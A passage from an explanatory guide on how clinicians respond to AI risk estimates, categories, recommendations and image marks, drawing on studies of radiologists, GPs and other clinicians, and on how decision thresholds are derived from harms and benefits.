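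The AI showed a probability for each possible finding. Radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider, which had six labelled bands from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and said whether each finding needed treatment or follow-up. Beforehand, they read about the model's development and performance, learned that it used only the X-ray, and saw its output for 50 example patients.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Data from the last two groups can show how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changes when the AI's estimate is on the screen.

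Many chest findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used a panel of five chest specialists as their standard. They counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%. The two broad findings in the main analysis are cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Against this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' estimates reached 0.88, so most radiologists had a lot to gain from combining the AI's estimates with their own.

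| Average | X-ray alone | Change with AI | Change with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the radiologist's and AI's estimates | 21.2 points | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Gap between the radiologist's estimate and the panel's verdict | 22.6 points | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Time per patient | 154 s | +5.9 s | +8.1 s |

The verdict in the second row is 100% if the panel judged the finding present and 0% if not, so smaller gaps are better. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to the AI's but no closer to the panel's verdicts. Clinical history brought them slightly closer to the verdicts. Reading with the AI took about 4% longer (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 11 seconds). The time figures exclude the group that always read with the AI second, because practice had made them faster by then.

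The AI's average effect on accuracy was close to zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists were more accurate with the AI when its estimate was below 20%, and less accurate when the estimate was in the middle of the scale. The AI also helped when they had been unsure, but hurt when they had been confident that a finding was absent. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average with more information, since they could always ignore it, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's estimates with their own judgement badly.

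### Underweighting and double counting

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' theorem with adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The radiologist's own odds already include the base rate. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own odds (d = 1), and uses a likelihood ratio that reflects only what the AI's estimate adds to their own evidence. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which means they underweighted the AI. Its likelihood ratio also ignored any overlap between the AI's estimate and the radiologists' own evidence, which means they treated the two as separate.

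In the pneumonia example, a radiologist using these weights would raise their estimate from 30% to about 55%. That is too low if the correct probability is 80% or 94%, and too high if the shadow is a scar.

Double counting can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist's estimate is 70%, the AI's is 30%, and the AI's estimate already accounts for everything the radiologist noticed. The correct estimate is then 30%. But 30% is three times the base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will count it in favour of pneumonia and, with the fitted weights, raise their estimate to 75%.

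In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with it than without it, although ideal updating would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that in 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own would shift the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. In those assessments, seeing the AI's estimate moved radiologists 4.2 points further from the panel's verdict.

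Underweighting alone wouldn't cause this, because a doctor who only underweights the AI's estimate adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough. A display that persuades doctors to give the AI more weight would reduce underweighting but make double counting more harmful.

The weight of 0.26 probably exaggerates how much the radiologists underweighted the AI. If two estimates share evidence, giving the second one less weight is sensible, even if the person has never thought about the overlap. When Agarwal and colleagues credited the AI only with information that the radiologist lacked, the weight was 0.53. That is still far below 1, but this version fitted the data much worse.

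In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, which used patient vignettes, Bruun, White and colleagues found that clinicians gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from another clinician. Dislike of machines therefore isn't an obvious explanation for the underweighting. People may hold on to their own opinions, whoever disagrees with them.

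### Should the AI and the radiologist work separately?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The AI agrees with the expert panel better than most radiologists do.
2. Radiologists still know things that the AI doesn't. Clinical history improves their estimates, and among cases with similar AI estimates, their own judgement still helps to predict the panel's verdict. Automating everything would waste this knowledge.
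3. Radiologists combine their knowledge with the AI's estimates so badly that seeing the estimates doesn't help on average.
4. Showing the estimates doesn't save reading time, but leaving the radiologist out saves all of it, at about $10 per patient.
5. The AI's estimate can be used to sort the cases. When it is close to zero, the AI alone does better than a radiologist who sees it. When it is in the middle, a radiologist without the AI does better than either the AI alone or a radiologist with it.

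The best way to divide cases between AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a missed finding. For cloudy areas in the lungs, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases that go to radiologists levels off at 51%, and in most of these the radiologist works without the AI. This arrangement would reduce the harm from errors and save $4.90 per patient in reading time, compared with having unaided radiologists read every case. Some breast-screening programmes already use an AI score in a similar way, to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram.

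Whether the AI beats most radiologists depends on the standard used to judge them. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialist panel with the average reading of the other participants, the AI fell from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and the 48th. The second standard isn't necessarily fairer, since participants may share habits that the specialists don't have, and neither standard is based on biopsy results. But the case for letting the AI decide alone is much weaker if it is only about as good as the typical radiologist. The finding that radiologists gain little from seeing the AI's estimates depends less on the standard. Across the alternative standards, the average effect of seeing them ranged from an improvement of 0.6 points to a worsening of 1.9.

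The analysis also treats each finding separately, although an X-ray can show many. The AI may rule out fluid around the lungs with high confidence but give an uncertain result for the heart. A radiologist then has to open the image anyway, and most of the saving is lost. Radiologists might also behave differently if they only receive cases with uncertain AI results, because they will know these are the hard ones even without seeing a percentage.

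The third step is the most important weakness for the design of displays. The experiment tested only one display, a list of probabilities beside the image, after a short training session and with no feedback on individual cases. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they calculate that many more patients should go to a radiologist with AI help if radiologists learned to combine the AI's estimates with their own judgement properly. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a bare percentage will help, but a different display still might.

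### GPs and QCancer

General practitioners (GPs) in England decide which patients with possible cancer symptoms to refer urgently to a specialist. The QCancer calculator estimates a patient's chance of having an undiagnosed cancer. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, showed QCancer's estimates to 157 GPs, including seven trainees, without naming the tool.

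Each GP read 20 vignettes about patients who might have bowel cancer. For each vignette, they estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the cancer and rated how likely they were to refer the patient, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely). They then saw the vignette again, with QCancer's estimate out of 100 next to their own, and could change both answers.

The GPs' first estimates were higher than QCancer's in 70% of responses and lower in 23%. After seeing QCancer's figure, they changed their referral rating in 808 of 3,140 responses (26%). Most of these changes were small, such as from "likely" to "highly likely". The GPs switched between referring and not referring in only 95 responses (3%), almost equally often in each direction.

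The GPs reversed few decisions, but they didn't ignore QCancer. Where they became less inclined to refer, their average estimate fell from 22.6% to 7.6%. English guidelines are based on a referral threshold of 3%, so a GP who followed it would refer at either figure. Few of these GPs seem to have had the threshold in mind, though. The study didn't mention it, and only four of the 94 who left comments did.

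Caution also affected how the GPs responded to the estimates. The odds that a GP would change their rating were about three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One GP wrote that a low figure from the algorithm "doesn't really influence" their answers, but that a high one does. Some caution is reasonable because missing a cancer is worse than making an unnecessary referral, but the 3% threshold is already low for that reason. A GP who adds further caution will send many people for tests they don't need. About half of the vignettes had a risk of 3% or less, yet the GPs leaned towards referral in 68% of responses after seeing QCancer's estimates.

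Decisions improved slightly. The share that fitted the 3% threshold rose from 63% to 68% if "uncertain" answers count as wrong, and from 75% to 78% if they are left out. Some of the gain therefore came from GPs giving a definite answer instead of "uncertain". GPs also seem to have learned from the feedback, because their initial estimates differed from QCancer's by an average of 17.3 points in the first session and 15.7 in the second.

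Half of the GPs read a description of how researchers had built and tested the algorithm. They felt more positive about the algorithm afterwards, but the description had no detectable effect on their referral decisions.

Kostopoulou and colleagues built the vignettes from the risk factors and symptoms that QCancer uses, so the GPs had almost no information that the algorithm didn't use. Their best answer was therefore to adopt QCancer's estimate, provided that it was well calibrated. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, a study with the same kind of task, found that GPs on average weighted the algorithm's estimate and their own equally. Equal weighting is better than ignoring the algorithm, but it still gives the algorithm too little weight in this task. It might be about right in a real consultation, since a GP who has known a patient for years has evidence that no calculator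 uses.

The radiologists' 0.26 is on a different scale from equal weighting, so the two can give the same result even though 0.26 seems much lower. In the pneumonia example, both combine 30% and 80% into an estimate of 55%.

The study has the usual limits of vignettes. Every patient had possible symptoms of bowel cancer, and the GPs had to give their own risk estimate before they saw QCancer's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. In practice, 19 of the 47 GPs who had a cancer calculator in their record system never used it.

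### When the advice has no number

Much software gives a category or a flag instead of a percentage. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied how people revise their estimates after this kind of advice. The participants were 377 members of the US public, not clinicians, and the task was not medical. They looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then gave either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer.

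If an AI's recommendation multiplies the odds by 4, Bayes' theorem implies that someone whose own estimate is 50% should move to 80%, while someone at 5% should move only to 17%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted a strong opinion, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it agreed with an opinion they already held fairly firmly. On average, "More likely Over 21" had no effect when a participant's own estimate was above about 62%.

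People seem to have treated the recommendation as a statement to agree or disagree with. Someone who puts the probability that a person is over 21 at 70% already thinks that is more likely, so the message seems to add nothing new. But if the AI's evidence is at least partly separate from their own, agreement should make them more confident. The same average pattern appeared among participants who had been told how accurate the AI was. It was less uniform across individuals, and just under half of the participants showed a clear point beyond which they stopped updating.

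The formula that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to radiologists did worse here than rules under which people move part of the way towards a belief that fits the message. This doesn't undermine the radiology results, because a percentage is a different kind of message from a flag. But it suggests that a doctor who already suspects sepsis may not become more certain after a "high risk" alert, even when they should, while one who had nearly ruled it out may change their mind by more than the alert justifies. Nobody has shown this pattern in clinicians, who see such alerts much more often than these participants did.

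### Should the display exaggerate the AI's confidence?

If clinicians give too little weight to a good AI's estimates, a designer might be tempted to show 95% when the model's estimate is 80%. This could lead to better care than showing the true estimate if it helps clinicians reach the right conclusion.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) studied how members of the public used advice shown with a confidence level. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated and right at least about 80% of the time. Participants changed their response only about half the time.

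Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. Their formula moves every confidence level away from 50% without changing which answer the AI favours or how its answers rank by confidence. In one simple version, 60% becomes 80%, and 80% becomes 92%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then randomly assigned new participants to see advice with either its original or an exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. In a second group, from the UK, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with exaggerated advice on a task about paintings and 1.7 points higher on a task about cities. Exaggeration helped because the advice was better than the participants' own answers, so anything that made them follow it more often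 improved their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say that it isn't suitable for practical use.

An experiment presented at the 2026 AAAI conference seems to suggest the opposite. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the labels were calibrated, but by 2 points when they were miscalibrated. With miscalibrated labels, participants more often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI and more often rejected correct advice.

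But Fregosi and colleagues use "miscalibrated" in an unusual sense, to mean that the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. In the terms used for risk models, they reversed the discrimination, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues damaged calibration and left discrimination unchanged. Fregosi and colleagues' result shows that people follow confidence labels even when the labels are misleading, but it doesn't show that exaggeration is harmful. Their comparison is also imperfect because the calibrated and miscalibrated labels appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference.

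A better reason not to exaggerate a clinical estimate is that the formula was made for questions with two equally plausible answers, where 50% means "no idea". Most medical risks are below 50% and still matter. The simple version that turns 80% into 92% would turn Anna's 20% into 8%, and a 5% risk of bowel cancer into 2%, which is below the threshold for referral. A designer could push estimates away from the base rate instead, but then the AI's mid-range estimates, which already misled radiologists, would look like even stronger evidence of disease.

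The exaggeration would also have to be very large. With the radiologists' fitted weights, a doctor whose own estimate is 30% would need to see an AI estimate of about 99.8% to settle on 80%. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists differed in how much weight they gave the AI, so a figure inflated for those who underweight it would mislead those who take it at face value. Doctors would presumably notice in time that many patients given "99.8%" turn out to be healthy, and would then discount the honest estimates too. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people adapt to exaggeration over time.

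Software could instead combine the two estimates openly. The doctor would enter an estimate first, and the software would then show a joint figure based on past cases for which it had the doctor's estimate, the AI's estimate and the eventual diagnosis. The software could use these cases to work out how much the two estimates usually overlap, which a doctor can't do from a single percentage. The combination with an AUC of 0.88 in the radiology experiment was a calculation of this kind, though no radiologist saw its results. Agarwal and colleagues leave the idea for future work because doctors who know that a formula will adjust their estimate may stop entering what they believe.

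## Risk categories, decision thresholds and recommendations

A doctor who sees that Anna has a 20% chance of a lung clot still has to decide whether to order a scan. Software can take over part of that decision by showing a category, such as "high risk", or a recommendation, such as "order a CT scan". A probability only describes the patient, so somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn it into a category, or judge whether an action's benefits outweigh its downsides at that level of risk to turn it into a recommendation.

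*Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* describes a planned display that combines risk categories, decision thresholds and recommendations for children in hospital with pneumonia. Staff would see a colour instead of the percentage chance that a child will need oxygen: green below 20%, yellow from 20% to 40% and red above 40%. Each colour comes with instructions. For a child at 39% (yellow), staff would check vital signs every two to four hours and ask a respiratory therapist for an early assessment. For a child at 41% (red), the therapist should come within two hours and staff should talk to intensive care.

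Many displays give a risk category without a recommendation, which can leave doctors unsure what to do. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, interviewed nine emergency physicians about software for treating injured children. One said that "medium risk" would leave them asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

Even a correct risk category doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, a randomised study, GPs assessed patients' heart risk correctly in 44% of cases without software and 71% with AI support. Correct decisions about statins rose from 35% to 64%, but correct decisions about referral for further tests went from 65% to 57%.

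### Deriving a threshold from harm and benefit

Suppose that scanning a patient who has a clot brings a benefit B, because doctors find the clot and treat it. Scanning a patient without one does a harm H, through radiation, the injected dye and wasted time. If the chance of a clot is p, the scan is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the harm is 1 and the benefit is 9, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

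With a threshold of 10%, a patient at 9.8% is labelled "low risk" and a patient at 10.2% is labelled "high risk". If a scan is worth 9 for a patient who has the condition and −1 for one who does not, its expected value is 0.098 × 9 − 0.902 × 1 = −0.02 for the first patient and +0.02 for the second. They get opposite labels, although the decision to scan makes little difference for either of them. A patient at 70% is also labelled "high risk", but the expected value of scanning that patient is 6.0.

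The formula can also be used in reverse, since a threshold t implies that the benefit is (1 − t)/t times the harm. England's 3% threshold for urgent cancer referral therefore implies that finding one cancer is worth about 32 unnecessary referrals. If Anna's doctor would start blood thinners before the scan only at a risk above 40%, the doctor judges the benefit of early treatment to a patient with a clot to be 1.5 times the harm to a patient without one. Anna's 20% risk is above the threshold for a scan but below the threshold for early treatment, so whether she is "high risk" depends on the decision.

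### Why the best statistic can give the wrong cut-off

Developers often choose the cut-off from the data, for example by finding the one that misclassifies the fewest patients. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can go wrong, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous.

An estimated 95% of women with an undetected cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer doctors detect. Detection therefore lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. Unnecessary surgery for a benign tumour causes severe complications in 5% of women, so the threshold for surgery is a cancer risk of 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The cut-off that misclassifies the fewest women in the study's data is 31%.

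In that dataset, 41% of the women had cancer. Applied to 1,000 such women, the two cut-offs would give roughly these results:

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms | Avoidable deaths and severe illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 44 |

Using the 31% cut-off results in 100 fewer mistakes but more than twice the harm, because that cut-off is chosen as if a missed cancer and a needless operation were equally bad. Wynants and colleagues add that a cut-off taken from one dataset, especially a small one, may not be the best for another.

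Another popular choice is the Youden index, which picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This also implies a judgement about harm. If 1% of patients are sick, there are 99 healthy patients for each sick one, so catching one more sick patient raises the sum as much as avoiding 99 false alarms. Using the index therefore means accepting up to 99 false alarms to find one more case. With a well-calibrated model, it sets the threshold at the base rate of 1%, regardless of the treatment's harms and benefits.

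### How deployed systems choose their cut-offs

In the review by Gray and colleagues, 64 systems give a risk category, but only 35 of them came with an explanation of the rule for assigning it. The cut-off was arbitrary in 17 of those 35. For example, one system calls any probability below 0.5 "low risk".

Another 11 systems used a cut-off that optimised a statistic. One of them is BASH-GN, the sleep apnoea questionnaire, whose developers used sensitivity and specificity to set the "high risk" threshold at 42.7%. By the formula, this threshold implies that the benefit of finding a case is only 1.3 times the harm of an unnecessary sleep study. A doctor who thought the benefit was four times the harm would use a threshold of 20%, and would send the woman whose result was "30.9%" and "low risk" for a sleep study.

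Some colour codes are based on how many patients should get each colour. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* describes a hospital system that gives a red icon ("very high risk") to patients at or above the 95th percentile of risk, a yellow icon to those from the 85th to the 94th, and no icon to the rest. This keeps the number of icons manageable for a ward with limited staff, but because red shows a patient's rank, it could mean a delirium risk of 15% or 60%.

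*Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* describes a similar decision for therapists who treat patients over the internet. Their tool turns a predicted symptom score into green, light red or dark red, with the two reds separating milder from more severe treatment failures. Its designers based the cut-offs on past patients' outcomes and calibrated the tool to show equal numbers of green and red signals.

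### Six meanings of "high risk"

Hospital patients sometimes develop blood clots because they are ill and lie still for days. Guidelines recommend preventive blood thinners only for patients at high risk, but don't specify what probability counts as high. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of setting that threshold, using records of 47,889 patients and a survey of 214 doctors at the Cleveland Clinic.

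| Basis for the threshold | Threshold | Share of patients at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any net health benefit, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35% |
| Benefit worth the cost, at $100,000 per year of healthy life | 1.0% | 30% |
| Doctors' prescribing | 1.25% | 26% |
| Cut-off of a widely used points score | 1.5% | 19% |
| Doctors' stated opinion | about 5% | about 4% |

The first and third rows come from the same decision model and differ only in whether it includes costs. That choice alone determines whether 30% or 100% of patients are classed as high risk, and a doctor could not tell from the label which choice the designers had made. The Youden index gives a threshold close to the cost-effective one, but only by coincidence. About 1% of the patients developed a clot, so the index would have given roughly the same threshold even if the drug had been far more dangerous.

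The prescribing figure is the risk at which a fitted curve gives a patient a 50% chance of receiving the drug. Only 26% of patients were above that risk, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that 61% received the drug. The survey's finding that doctors' definitions of high risk ranged from 1% to 10% is easier to interpret. A percentage alone would lead them to treat the same patient differently, which is a good argument for an agreed threshold.

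### Recommendations in an emergency

Mastrianni and colleagues tested whether a recommendation helps when clinicians have very little time to decide. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians from six US hospital systems, and analysed the decisions of 34. Each worked through 12 cases based on real injured children. In each case, a voice spent about a minute and a half describing the accident and then the examination. Participants had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery, among other things, no later than 30 seconds after the description ended.

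Every participant saw twelve cases. Three had no AI, and three had a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation for each of the two treatments after the voice finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Display | Correct, if settled while the voice was speaking | Correct, if settled afterwards | Odds of a correct decision compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
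|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% | – |
| Collected information | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information, risk and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Only the full display was clearly better than no AI. Its advantage was larger for borderline decisions, where the patient's estimated risk was in or near the middle range (odds ratio 2.23, 1.29 to 3.87). The displays had no detectable effect on how long participants took.

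The timing of the answers weakens this evidence for recommendations. In the cases with recommendations, answers that participants settled before the recommendation appeared were 64% correct, compared with 55% for the same display without one. Part of this gap arises because participants who corrected a mistake afterwards count in the later column. Expecting a recommendation may also have made people more careful, or the difference may be chance. After a correct recommendation appeared, participants changed a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 203 decisions. The difference between the two displays was also not statistically significant, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the risk prediction and the recommendation because they appeared together.

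Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in two of them. Mastrianni and colleagues found that whether the recommendation was correct had no significant effect on accuracy, but their test included the third of decisions in which participants had moved on before the recommendation appeared. When participants did see it, they were right 65% of the time after a correct recommendation and 51% after a wrong one. Most participants had already made up their minds by the time the advice appeared, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using much of the good advice.

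The clinicians also disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some worried about the legal consequences of overruling the software, which is less likely to be a concern when the software shows only a probability.

### The same model with and without advice

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) reports on a Dutch hospital that tried both formats on real patients. The model estimated the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, with an AUC of 0.68.

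In the first study, the researchers randomised 79 anaesthesia physicians, who treated more than 12,000 patients. Half of the physicians saw each patient's probability on the screen throughout the operation. They gave more anti-nausea drugs than their colleagues, but their patients were sick just as often. In the second study, the hospital added a recommendation, based largely on existing guidelines, about preventive treatment at each level of risk. Prescribing changed more than in the first study, and fewer patients were sick.

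The second study compared the periods before and after the change, without randomisation, so something else may have improved in the meantime. Of its 42 senior physicians, 34 had taken part in the first trial and received its results, which may have encouraged them to prescribe more. But both prescribing and nausea changed most in the patients with the highest estimated risk, as one would expect if the recommendations were responsible.

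Interviews and a survey during the first trial suggest why the percentage alone had so little effect. Physicians found it hard to use a probability to decide how many drugs to give during an operation, a decision they normally made by intuition. They also had to weigh the probability against facts outside the model, such as a patient's risk of an irregular heartbeat from a particular drug.

A recommendation that improves care when correct can also do more harm when wrong. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* by varying only the style of the advice. They gave 438 clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The clinicians could send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. The researchers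 randomly varied each man's race and religion.

One group saw no AI output. The others saw output from either an unbiased model or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The output was directive for some clinicians ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and descriptive for others ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The table gives odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

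| Advice | Calling the police when the AI suggested it | Calling the police for a Black rather than a white man |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.17) |
| Directive, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 0.72 (0.50 to 1.04) |
| Directive, biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) |
| Descriptive, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.41) |
| Descriptive, biased model | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) |

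Clinicians followed the biased model when it recommended an action and disregarded it when it only flagged a risk. This difference is large, and the intervals don't overlap. The evidence that the wording changed racial bias is weaker because the intervals for 1.54 and 1.12 overlap widely.

The descriptive version also reduced the influence of the unbiased model, so clinicians were less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. The two versions differed in more than wording. When the AI flagged no risk of violence, the directive version recommended medical help, while the descriptive version showed nothing.

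### When the label is wrong

Radiologists grade mammograms with BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each category has a usual next step, such as routine screening or a biopsy, so suggesting the wrong category is close to recommending the wrong next step. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with category suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

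| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were correct, radiologists performed about equally well whatever their experience, so a hospital that tested them only on such cases would think them equally good. But every reading came with a suggestion, so it's impossible to tell from the figures how many of the errors were caused by automation bias.

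AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study from July 2026 in which 10 readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system. On the 14 cancer cases that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the breast was healthy. If so, clinicians may also read the empty space that the delirium system shows for low-risk patients as a "low risk" label.

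RSNA, the radiological society that published Dratsch's study, reports a suggestion that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. This sounds plausible, since clinicians are more likely to doubt "category 4, 55%" than "category 4". The radiologists who saw CheXpert's percentages did give them too little weight. But their images, AI and training also differed from those in Dratsch's study, so comparing the two experiments can't establish that the percentages made them more sceptical.

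Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors notice over time that a label is wrong. They ran two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. For each of 60 invented patients with an invented disease, participants chose whether to give a new drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the drug worked equally well in both groups.

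In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effect was 50 percentage points. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Participants then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Rated effectiveness | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high sensitivity | 89% | 70 | 50 |
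| 1, low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The label affected the evidence participants collected. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to judge what happens without the drug. Because those patients got the drug more often, their expected recovery rate was about 65%, compared with 48% for the "low sensitivity" group. A doctor who looked only at recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. In a hospital, too, a label that determines who gets treatment can produce results that appear to confirm it.

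This explanation doesn't fully account for the second experiment, in which participants left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still rated a useless drug at 47. Vinas and colleagues attribute this partly to a general tendency to credit a treatment when recoveries are common.

The experiments gave physicians no information except the label. In practice, a doctor would also know the patient's history and could ask where the classification came from, and many would expect a hospital to have tested it. The results are best read as a warning that experience alone may not be enough to identify a bad category.

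### Choosing what to show

Categories and recommendations make most sense when many clinicians face the same decision, the threshold is well founded and there is little time. For this reason, Wynants and colleagues accept risk groups tied to a recommended action in emergency care. They prefer a calibrated percentage when there is time to talk, because patients may weigh the harms differently from the people who set the threshold. Recommendations did not speed up decisions in the trauma experiment, so the usual claim that categories save time remains unproven here.

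A sharp cut-off in the wrong place makes a whole group of patients miss out on treatment, whereas patients close to a well-placed one lose little by falling on the wrong side. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for signs of misplaced cut-offs in hospital data on laboratory values and blood pressure. In intensive care, the risk of death rises with creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, up to a moderately high level and then falls, although the patients with the highest levels have the worst kidneys. This is probably because those patients more often get dialysis-like treatment, which might also help some patients with lower levels. The data are observational and don't involve AI categories, but a cut-off on a risk estimate could create the same kind of gap in treatment.

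A recommendation also depends on someone's values, as the two blood-clot thresholds from the same model show. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, argues that systems recommending actions must presuppose value judgements. It adds that purely descriptive systems aren't neutral either, though they leave more of the judgement to the clinician.

Showing the probability, the threshold and the recommendation together would keep most of the advantages of each. For Anna, the screen could show "20% chance of a clot. Scan recommended above 10%, assuming that finding a clot is worth nine unnecessary scans." Her doctor gets a clear next step and can see when it doesn't apply. If Anna had once reacted badly to the injected dye, so that an unnecessary scan would do three times the usual harm, the threshold would rise to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, which is above her 20% risk. If the screen showed only "scan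 recommended", the doctor would know about the reaction but not that it was enough to change the recommendation.

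## Marks and confidence scores on medical images

Suppose Anna's doctor orders the CT scan and a second model reads it. The radiologist's screen can show the result as text ("clot, right lower lobe"), a confidence score, a box or outline around the suspected clot, or a heat map, or it can show the result beside example scans of other patients with clots. Many products show several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones help.

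### How software produces each element

A typical image model divides the picture into a coarse grid. For each square, it measures how strongly the image shows visual features it learned in training, such as textures and edges. It then combines these measurements into a score for each disease. The text finding names the disease with the highest score, or every disease whose score passes a cut-off. The confidence score is usually that disease's score on a scale from 0 to 100, and it may not be calibrated.

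A model needs extra training data to draw boxes around lesions. Radiologists first box the lesions in many images, and the model learns to predict where boxes belong in new ones. A model that outlines lesions learns to label each pixel as lesion or background. Developers train both kinds of model to locate the disease itself, and they can check how well the models' marks match those of radiologists.

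A heat map of the model's "attention" usually needs no drawn lesions. One widely used method, Grad-CAM, works backwards from the diagnosis:

1. The software calculates how much the score for that diagnosis would rise if each visual feature were slightly stronger. The average over the grid is the feature's weight.
2. In each square, it multiplies the strength of every feature by its weight and adds up the results. If a square has strengths of 3 and 1 for two features with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, its total is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.3.
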